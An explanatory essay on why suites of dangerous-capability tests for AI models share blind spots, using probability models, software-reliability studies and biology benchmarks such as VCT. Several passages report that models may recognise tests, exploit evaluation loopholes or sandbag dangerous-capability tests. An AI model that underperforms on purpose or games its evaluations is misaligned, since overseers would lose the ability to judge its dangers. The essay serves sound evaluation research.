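# Gaps shared by whole suites of dangerous capability tests, and how they limit confidence in a pass

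## What a shared gap is and how it differs from a missing test

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computer network. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some government institutes run their own. One test covers very little, so evaluators run many. A suite is the set of tests whose results they read together for one model and one kind of harm. An aggregate pass means that the model stayed below the level the evaluators regard as dangerous on every test in the suite. A suite may have too few tests, which is fairly easy to fix. It may also consist entirely of one type of test, such as written questions or attacks on simulated computers that nobody defends, and then it has weaknesses that adding more tests of that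 type won't fix.

Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from late 2026, are a recent case. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one exercise from the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. Most participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model (13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario). Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic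 concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological risk.

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will treat a model as more dangerous and protect it accordingly. Whether a model stays below a threshold therefore affects whether the developer may release it and with what safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by an independent team with over 100 expert advisers, describes what developers have done without a pass. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

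The level that counts as dangerous is often a matter of judgement. The same blogger agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but wants to know what higher score would have reversed it. The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls that a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A danger that arises in some other way would then fall outside the threshold before anyone had run a test.

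### From a low score to a claim of safety

An aggregate pass relies on rule-out, which treats poor test results as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic applied this reasoning to capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built program to retrieve a hidden string of text. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, quotes the passage. Anthropic argued that real systems typically run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated intrusion attempts, so a model that could meaningfully help with real attacks should solve the exercises consistently. By the same argument, a model that lacks the skills to solve them is unlikely to run an operation alone or to be much use to an expert.

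This inference is sensible because the exercise is easier than the real thing, but it needs two further assumptions. The first is that every route to the harm requires the skill. A model that is bad at exploiting memory errors might still write an email that gets an employee's password. The second is that the model failed because it lacked the ability. If it had poor tools or held back, the low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill.

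Tests also can no longer rule out a capability once models score well on them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that scores were too high for the tests to show that the model was incapable. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

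How much a low score is worth depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers want to measure. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, take the term from the social sciences, where psychologists needed it for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and extroversion. They reviewed more than 400 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. About half of the benchmark papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

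The effects that matter for dangerous capabilities occur in the real world. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University think tank, lists questions such as whether access to a model increases a malicious actor's chance of success, and whether the answer depends on the user's expertise. Evaluators can't ethically recruit terrorists to find out, so they measure something related and infer the rest. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends judging that inference with two questions from graduate-school journal clubs: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? The example is a paper that claims a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it, though the cells could also be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a suite of written questions measures a model's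 answers, but people want to draw conclusions about what somebody could do with those answers.

### Topic gaps

A shared gap in a suite of dangerous capability tests is a part of the real danger that no test in the suite can detect, because all the tests have the same limitation. It differs from a topic gap, which is a subject that the suite leaves out but that another test of the usual type could cover. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent whose evaluation suite might test refunds, cancellations and escalations. If nobody wrote a test about exchanges, the suite would have a topic gap. If every simulated customer were patient and typed in full sentences, it would have a shared gap, because adding a test about exchanges with another patient customer would not show how the agent copes with an angry one.

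The best count of topic gaps is in *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which measures how well popular public benchmarks cover the subjects in the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Code lists 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do) that matter for large-scale risk. Prandi and colleagues took six benchmarks, most of them found in the published reports of five large developers, and had an AI model assign each of the 194,955 questions to the categories it tests. They then compared the model's labels with experts' labels on 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

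Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. Offensive hacking had 31 questions and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17, while a model's tendency to state falsehoods had over 100,000.

The six benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning, social bias and similar subjects, while developers use specialised suites to test for weapons or hacking capabilities. The study therefore shows that public benchmarks are a poor substitute for those suites, but it doesn't measure how complete the suites are. The accuracy check is also weak evidence about the rare categories. If the classifier's counts are about right, a sample of 597 questions would contain an average of 0.05 questions on weapons, so the experts would almost certainly have seen none. The zeros are still plausible because most of the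 collection consists of exam questions.

New questions could fill all three empty categories without testing the capabilities, because a question can cover a subject without requiring the ability. The capability with the most questions in the study, 9,502, was processing several media, such as images and sound alongside text. Prandi and colleagues point out that the great majority of these questions contain no image or sound. They refer to visual matters in words, as when a geometry question describes a diagram, so they don't test whether a model can process other media. A written question about self-replication would have the same defect. It would raise the count for that category from zero to one without making it any clearer whether the model could copy itself onto a rented server.

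### Shared gaps

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely a field's benchmarks can share one limitation. It reviews 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test whether AI agents (models that use tools and take actions over several steps) behave safely. The benchmarks cover a broad range of subjects, including fraud, privacy and collusion between agents, but their methods vary much less. In 34 of the 40, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with real or imitation tools. Four use containers, which give the agent real tools inside an isolated software package. One uses a language model to make up the tools' responses, and one lets the agent act on live systems.

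So five of the 40 benchmarks are containerised or live. A 41st benchmark on a neglected subject might be worth having, but if it ran in a sandbox, the number would still be five. Nearly all the benchmarks would still miss anything an agent does only when it faces a live system. Adding tests that share this gap therefore can't reduce doubt below a certain level, which depends on how much of the danger lies inside the gap.

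Bean and colleagues recommend checking a benchmark's convergent validity, meaning whether its results agree with those of other benchmarks that measure similar things. This check can expose a flaw peculiar to one benchmark, but it can't detect a gap that all the benchmarks share, because such a gap won't make their results disagree.

Benchmarks can also share a gap when their results differ widely. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the four ranked the models alike. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks measured different risks, and four is a small number. Yet all four had the same limitation, as none involved a live system. Two were sandboxed and two were containerised.

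Whether a gap is shared depends on which tests a suite contains, and adding a test of another type can close it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives an example. It covers what Anthropic calls safety evaluations, which measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm rather than its specific capabilities, but its warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" applies to capability tests too. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's argument that single-prompt tests miss risks that build up over a conversation. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Even ten thousand more single prompts would not reveal this, though a modest number of longer conversations might.

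The post also warns that seemingly minor format choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, or how the answer options are ordered, can change results. If a whole suite uses one format, any distortion from that format affects every score. A developer can reduce this risk by mixing methods. OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, combines automated tests with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

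Shared gaps last partly because mixing methods can be slow and realistic tests can be dangerous. Li and colleagues mention that ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, needs about 15 minutes where a real sandbox needs about eight hours. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, temporarily stopped running many of the evaluations that give models internet access. This was prudent, but it makes the remaining tests less like real use.

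### The direction of a gap

A gap between tests and reality can make a model look less capable of harm than it is, which weakens confidence in a pass. It can also make a model look more capable of harm than it would be in practice, which weakens confidence in an alarm.

Bean and colleagues describe how a benchmark's answer format can hide a capability. Many benchmarks require answers in a particular data format, and a model that handles the format badly can appear incapable of a wide range of tasks it could perform. ToolEmu errs the other way, by overstating risk. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it flagged to be real-world risks, so nearly a third were false alarms.

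The direction of a gap matters because a gap that exaggerates a model's ability can make a pass more convincing. If the exercises are easier than real attacks and the model still fails them, the case for ruling out the dangerous capability is stronger. Anthropic made this argument about its hacking challenges. A test's lack of realism is therefore not always a reason to discount a pass.

Li and colleagues say that more realistic benchmarks consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones on similar risks, which would mean that sandboxes hide danger. The evidence is thin, since only five benchmarks are containerised or live, and it compares published results from different tasks and often different models. It also concerns how agents behave rather than what they are able to do. A live network could well bring out more misbehaviour from an agent while defeating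 more of its attacks, so the finding can't be applied to dangerous capabilities without further evidence.

Four shared gaps are common in suites of dangerous capability tests, and each of them can in principle work both ways.

| Shared gap | How it can hide a danger | How it can exaggerate a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Written format | Questions leave out practical help, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment | High scores reflect knowledge that a novice might be unable to use in a laboratory |
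| Short tasks | Nobody sees what the model could achieve over weeks | Success on small, tidy pieces may not add up to a finished project |
| Simulated targets | The simulation lacks openings that live systems and real people offer | No defender notices the attack or responds to it |
| Common test conditions | Weak tools, or a model's recognition that it is in a test, can lower every score | Loopholes in the scoring can earn credit for work that the model did not do |

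Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by type of harm. For example, only a laboratory trial can establish how far scores on written biology tests overstate what novices can do in a lab.

Bengio and colleagues worry most about the last row. They write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real-world use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Exploiting a loophole in a capability test makes a model's score too high, but a model that recognises the test might score too low if it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic accepts in its Risk Report that models could sandbag dangerous capability tests, either on a human's instruction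 or by their own choice.

Anthropic has figures on test recognition from automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model with the biology pass. Investigators looked for signs in the model's internal states that it took the situation for a test and let this shape a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this recognition changes the model's behaviour.

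## Why further tests of the same type stop reducing the doubt

Two probabilities determine how much a suite can reduce doubt about a model. The miss rate, m, is the probability that one test fails to show a dangerous capability within its reach. For example, the model may make a mistake on one exercise, or a grader may misread an answer, and another test can then reveal the capability. The gap share, g, is the probability that a dangerous capability, if the model has it, lies wholly inside the shared gap. Running more tests of the same type makes up for a high miss rate but does not change the gap share.

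### The limit

Take a model that really is dangerous and a suite of n tests. With probability g the danger lies inside the gap, and the model passes every test. With probability 1 − g the danger is within reach, and each test misses it with probability m. If the misses are independent, meaning that one miss makes another no more likely, the chance that all n tests miss it is m multiplied by itself n times, or mⁿ. The chance that a dangerous model gets an aggregate pass is therefore

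g + (1 − g)mⁿ

As n grows, mⁿ shrinks towards zero and the whole expression tends to g.

Evaluators also want to know how likely a model is to be dangerous after it has passed. They can calculate this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. A pass multiplies these odds by the chance that a dangerous model passes, divided by the chance that a harmless one does. If harmless models always pass, the multiplier is g + (1 − g)mⁿ, which is never smaller than g. A pass can therefore lower the odds of danger by at most a factor of 1/g. If the gap share is a quarter, the limit is a factor of four, however many tests the suite has.

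### A worked example

Suppose evaluators initially put the probability that a model is dangerous at 20%, and that m is 0.3 and g is 0.25. These figures are invented, and estimating g for a real suite is harder. A dangerous model then passes one test with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475. The chance that the model is dangerous and passes is 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.095, and the chance that it is harmless and passes is 0.8. After a pass, the probability of danger is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.8), or 10.6%.

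| Number of tests | Chance that a dangerous model passes them all | Probability of danger after a pass | The same, if someone treats the tests as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 25.0% | 5.9% | practically zero |

Most of the benefit comes from the first three tests. The first test exposes more than half of all dangerous models, but a sixth would expose only about one in 200 of the dangerous models that passed the first five. After five passes, over 99% of the remaining chance that a model is dangerous comes from the gap the tests share.

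The last column shows the result of an easy mistake. Evaluators might try each test on models they know to be dangerous and correctly find that it misses 47.5% of them. If they then calculate the chance that a dangerous model passes all five tests as 0.475 to the fifth power, they will put the probability of danger at 0.6%, about a tenth of the true figure. This calculation treats the tests as independent, but a model whose danger lies in the gap they share will pass all five for the same reason.

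If one test of another type, such as a laboratory trial alongside written questions, is added to the five and detects half of what lies in the gap, the probability of danger after a pass falls from 5.9% to about 3.1%. That is a much larger drop than 45 more tests of the original type would produce. A second laboratory trial may catch some of the other half if the first missed it by chance. If laboratory trials of this kind can't detect the other half at all, the tests still share a smaller gap, and repeating them can't lower the probability below a new limit.

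The evaluators' initial estimate of the probability of danger also matters. If they start at 50%, no number of passes on the original tests brings it below 20%. If they start at 2%, it ends at about 0.5%, but most of the reassurance comes from the initial estimate rather than the tests.

### If the assumptions fail

Real tests sometimes raise false alarms, so harmless models don't always pass, but this doesn't change the limit. The suite can't distinguish a model whose danger lies wholly inside the gap from a harmless one. Both set off false alarms equally often, so false alarms don't affect the odds that a model that passes is one rather than the other. They do make large suites awkward to use. If each of fifty tests has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has only a 36% chance of passing them all. Evaluators who respond by excusing occasional failures will miss a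 larger share of dangerous models.

Misses are unlikely to be fully independent, even for dangers the tests can reach, because some dangers are harder to detect than others. Suppose that half of the reachable dangers have a miss rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.5. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that five tests all miss a reachable danger rises from 0.2% to 1.6%, and the probability of danger after a pass rises from 5.9% to 6.1%. More tests would eventually lower that probability to the same limit.

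Nobody knows g exactly, but only its average matters. Evaluators who think g is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45 should use the average, 0.25, and again reach 5.9%. A real danger may also lie partly inside the gap, but this matters little. The formula treats such a danger as within the tests' reach, though its miss rate may be high.

The problem is worse if a developer adjusts a model until it passes. Training might teach the model to do badly on these particular tests without removing the capability. The miss rate would then approach 1, so a pass would be very weak evidence even against dangers the tests could otherwise detect, and the probability of danger would stay close to the initial 20%.

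### Correlated noise

A shared gap is easy to confuse with correlated noise, which also limits how much repeating tests can help. Noise is random error in a score. If one grader marks every test in a suite and happens to be strict that week, all the scores will be too low. The correlation between two such errors, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together exactly.

Statisticians measure the spread of errors by their variance. If one score has variance σ², the average of n scores with unrelated errors has variance σ²/n. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. To find how many independent tests would give an equally precise average, one sets this equal to σ²/k and solves for k:

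k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five tests are worth 1.7 independent ones, fifty are worth 1.96, and no number of tests is worth more than 2.

A noisy score still depends on the capability. A model far above the dangerous level will usually score well even with a strict grader, so evaluators can allow for noise by setting the pass mark well below the level they fear. They can also measure the noise by having another grader score the same answers and seeing how much the scores change. If all the tests in a suite share a gap, their scores do not depend on the danger they miss, so no pass mark is low enough, and rerunning the suite gives the same clean result.

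### Programs that fail together

Software engineers met the problem of shared failures decades ago. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote among the versions, in the hope that different programmers will make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

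Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of that hope in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* compared 27 versions of one program, which read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random cases before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been tested on several million.

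Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting about 180 degrees. The shared faults turned up at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

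One possible explanation from Knight and Leveson is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. Another is that ordinary checking removes the slips peculiar to one programmer but leaves the misconceptions that many share. Either could apply to dangerous capability tests, whose designers read the same papers and use similar tools. Careful checking of each test would then remove the defects unique to it but leave the shared ones.

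The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson object in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics misdescribed their work.

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers have no contact. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this by defining an input's difficulty as the proportion of possible programmers whose versions would get it wrong. They compare the situation to tossing two coins under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under the other. Each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, because the same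 condition affects them both. Eckhardt and Lee prove that versions fail independently on average only if practically every input is equally difficult, which they think unlikely in most applications.

Small differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly reduce the benefit of adding versions. In one of their examples, a typical version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it actually takes 17. In another example, some inputs cause at least half of all versions to fail, and the failure rate never falls below five in a million, however many versions vote.

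The same model yields the formula for a suite of tests, with a different condition for failure. A vote goes wrong when most of the versions are wrong, but a suite misses a danger only if every test misses it. A danger's difficulty, d, is the chance that a test of the usual type misses it. The chance that n tests all miss a danger is then the average of dⁿ over all dangers. As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero for every danger with d below 1, so the average approaches the share of dangers with d equal to 1, which make up the shared gap. If a quarter of dangers have d = 1 and the rest have d = 0.3, the average is g + (1 − g)mⁿ with the worked example's figures, g = 0.25 and m = 0.3.

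Eckhardt and Lee also doubt that a single correlation coefficient can describe how failures coincide, and the worked example supports their doubt. In that example, the results of any two tests have a correlation of 0.37 across dangerous models. By the formula for correlated noise, even an unlimited number of such tests would be worth only 2.7 independent ones. Assuming 2.7 independent tests, each missing 47.5% of dangerous models, gives a 3.2% probability of danger. This is much more accurate than treating all fifty tests as independent, but it is still little more than half of the correct 5.9%.

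Experiments may not be able to settle whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Concluding from an aggregate pass that a model is safe is an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what this implies for scientific reports that give a catastrophe a very low probability. Such a report gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. Readers want the probability without that condition. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is not, then

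P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | ¬A)P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

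The same calculation reproduces the worked example. The argument from the suite is sound if the tests could detect any danger the model had. If it is sound, five passes leave a 0.06% probability of danger. If it is flawed, the passes carry no information and the probability stays at 20%. Passing also raises the chance of a flaw from 25% to 29.4%, because a model is more likely to pass when the tests cannot detect its danger. The overall probability of danger is therefore 0.706 × 0.06% + 0.294 × 20%, or 5.9%, nearly all of it from the case in which the argument is flawed.

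Ord and colleagues point out that the correction matters most when the claimed probability is very low. A small chance of a flaw hardly changes an estimate of 10%, but it can far outweigh an estimate of one in a million. Similarly, a shared gap weakens the strongest claims of safety the most.

Ord and colleagues write that an argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculations. In a capability suite, the theory might be that someone who lacks the written knowledge cannot do the practical work. The model might be a simulated network that stands in for a real one. A calculation error might be a bug in a scoring script. Another test of the same type, with its own script, could expose the bug, but it would rely on the same theory and the same kind of simulation.

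### Arguments with several legs

A second argument reduces the doubt if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Safety engineers call such arguments legs. The safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs to support a claim about the software in its main protection system.

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) start with a single line of argument. If software handles 4,603 test demands without failing, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests were representative of real use. If they are only 99% sure that the tests were representative, and cautiously treat the claim as false if they were not, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More failure-free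 demands would reduce the first 1%, but not the 1% that comes from doubt about whether the tests were representative. Bloomfield and Littlewood conclude that there is "a limit to the value of collecting more evidence of the same kind". Doubt about the tests limits confidence here much as the gap share does for a suite.

They then add a second leg. Each leg has a 10% chance of depending on a false assumption, and each leaves a 10% doubt even if its assumption is true. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. Two legs give 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both assumptions are false, and 89.1% if that chance is 1%. If the assumptions are always false together, confidence stays at 81%. Two written tests that both assume that written knowledge predicts practical ability are an example of this last case.

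Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence between legs in practice, because finding that one assumption is false suggests that the engineers misunderstand the system in other ways too. They give the example of physicists around the world, who measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century and checked one another's work, yet still overestimated the accuracy of their results.

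A second leg can still reduce doubt substantially. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model an argument with one leg of testing and one of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Under one plausible set of beliefs, either leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%.

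*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The overall conclusion depends on several claims all being true. The paper conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach even in the individual claims, especially those that involve judgements about the future. It suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might support higher confidence.

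### When good news lowers confidence

Favourable evidence can also make a safety claim less credible. In one example that Littlewood and Wright construct, an assessor is 99.6% confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After the program handles 17,921 test demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%.

The reason is that a spotless record casts doubt on the oracle, the assessor's means of judging whether each output is correct. The assessor's beliefs imply that a typical acceptable program fails about once in 2,500 demands, so a working oracle should have reported about seven failures. In this model, a faulty oracle reports none. The spotless record therefore raises the probability that the oracle is faulty from 0.6% to 47%. That raises doubt about the program too, because the assessor believes that a faulty oracle often goes with a faulty specification,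 and that a program written to a faulty specification is less reliable.

Adding a second leg can have the same effect. In another example, confidence starts at 80%. Testing alone raises it to 99.96% and verification alone raises it to 96.6%, but the two together raise it only to 96.7%, so an assessor who already has the test results loses confidence when the proof succeeds. A program that is good enough but not perfect almost always fails the proof, because any fault will show up. The proof is therefore likely to succeed only if the program is perfect or the specification is wrong. The assessor gives a perfect program about a 1% chance, and under the model's assumptions every program passes if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore leads the assessor to consider a wrong specification much more likely than after testing alone.

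Littlewood and Wright found these cases by a numerical search, and some of the beliefs are extreme. They take no position on whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. They also prove that, in their model, passing every test can never lower confidence that a program is perfect, because a perfect program always passes.

For the same reason, a pass can't raise the probability of danger in the worked example, where harmless models always pass, but it could if harmless models often failed. For example, a model might write excellent software but solve none of a set of elementary hacking exercises. A harmless model of that ability would normally solve a few, so broken tools or deliberate underperformance would be natural explanations for the zero. If dangerous models were more likely than harmless ones to underperform on purpose, the low score could be evidence of danger. In the worked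 example with five tests, if dangerous models passed as often as before but harmless models passed the whole suite less than about a quarter of the time, a pass would raise the probability of danger above the initial 20%.

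## Written biology tests and work in a real laboratory

In biology, developers test models mostly with written questions, although making a dangerous pathogen takes work with cells, reagents and instruments. In one February 2026 study, AI help made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, but in another from the same month, it made no clear difference to how many novices completed a series of laboratory tasks.

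### Three written tests

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI developers' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Three public benchmarks appeared most often.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg find that many resemble science quiz questions. They suggest this is because the test's makers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

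LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful assistant to a biologist. Its multiple-choice questions involve recalling the scientific literature, reading figures and tables, searching databases, interpreting DNA sequences and finding mistakes in protocols (the written instructions for experiments). For the protocol questions, FutureHouse put errors into public protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and they point out that a malicious person could look up the correct version. A model that does badly on these questions might therefore still be useful to such a person.

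The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. They cover what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Many include images, and the makers tried to write questions that an internet search would not answer. The test-taker must pick out every true statement from a list of usually four to ten, so random guessing would get at most about 6% of questions right. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialisms.

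Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real danger than the other two because it covers practical problems in working with viruses. Many of its questions also draw on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually learned through practice or from experienced colleagues. But a written question can test only the part of that knowledge that someone has managed to put into words.

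### What the suites left out

In Ho and Berg's June 2025 review, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said whether they tested for biological risk. Some of the remaining tests measured uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI help than with other resources such as the internet. These were often text-based too. Participants might write a plan for obtaining a weapon, but the trial would not test whether they could carry it out.

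The suites therefore left two barriers largely untested: hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. People who doubt that language models make biological weapons much more likely tend to base their doubt on these barriers.

Ho and Berg think the doubters have a point but may overstate it. Expert virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but could not rule it out either. They largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on those grounds.

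In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks. By the time of the review, they had overtaken the experts on most of them, and WMDP and the commonly used parts of LAB-Bench were largely saturated. Models still had room to improve on VCT. Since then, the latest models working alone have scored between 55% and 61% on it, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times. SecureBio has also tested an unreleased OpenAI model from June 2026 that beat all the others it had tried on VCT. The model outscored every earlier one on three measures, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

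Models still score far below 100% on VCT, but they already outscore individual experts, so the test can no longer show that they lack the knowledge it covers. Models can quickly outscore experts on newer tests too. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model beat the median human expert on all three computer-based tasks.

Some scores are still low because the model refuses to answer. On two other SecureBio tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did well on those they answered. SecureBio therefore corrects for refusals before it compares models. Without the correction, a low score would partly reflect the model's safeguards, which a determined user might get around, rather than its knowledge.

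### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, measured how much AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. They used eight sets of tasks, including VCT, LAB-Bench and several programming exercises. Participants had either the internet and several leading models from mid-2025, or only the internet without any AI features.

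Ten people answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Most had backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, each in only one condition. Participants had ample time, up to an hour and a half for a VCT question and 13 hours for the longest exercise.

Zhang and colleagues report that AI help made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. On VCT, their average rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. They also beat the experts on two of the other three sets with expert scores.

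On the eighth set, a long virology exercise, people scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because participants no longer had to find the relevant literature. If so, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from finding information that the internet group could not find in the time allowed.

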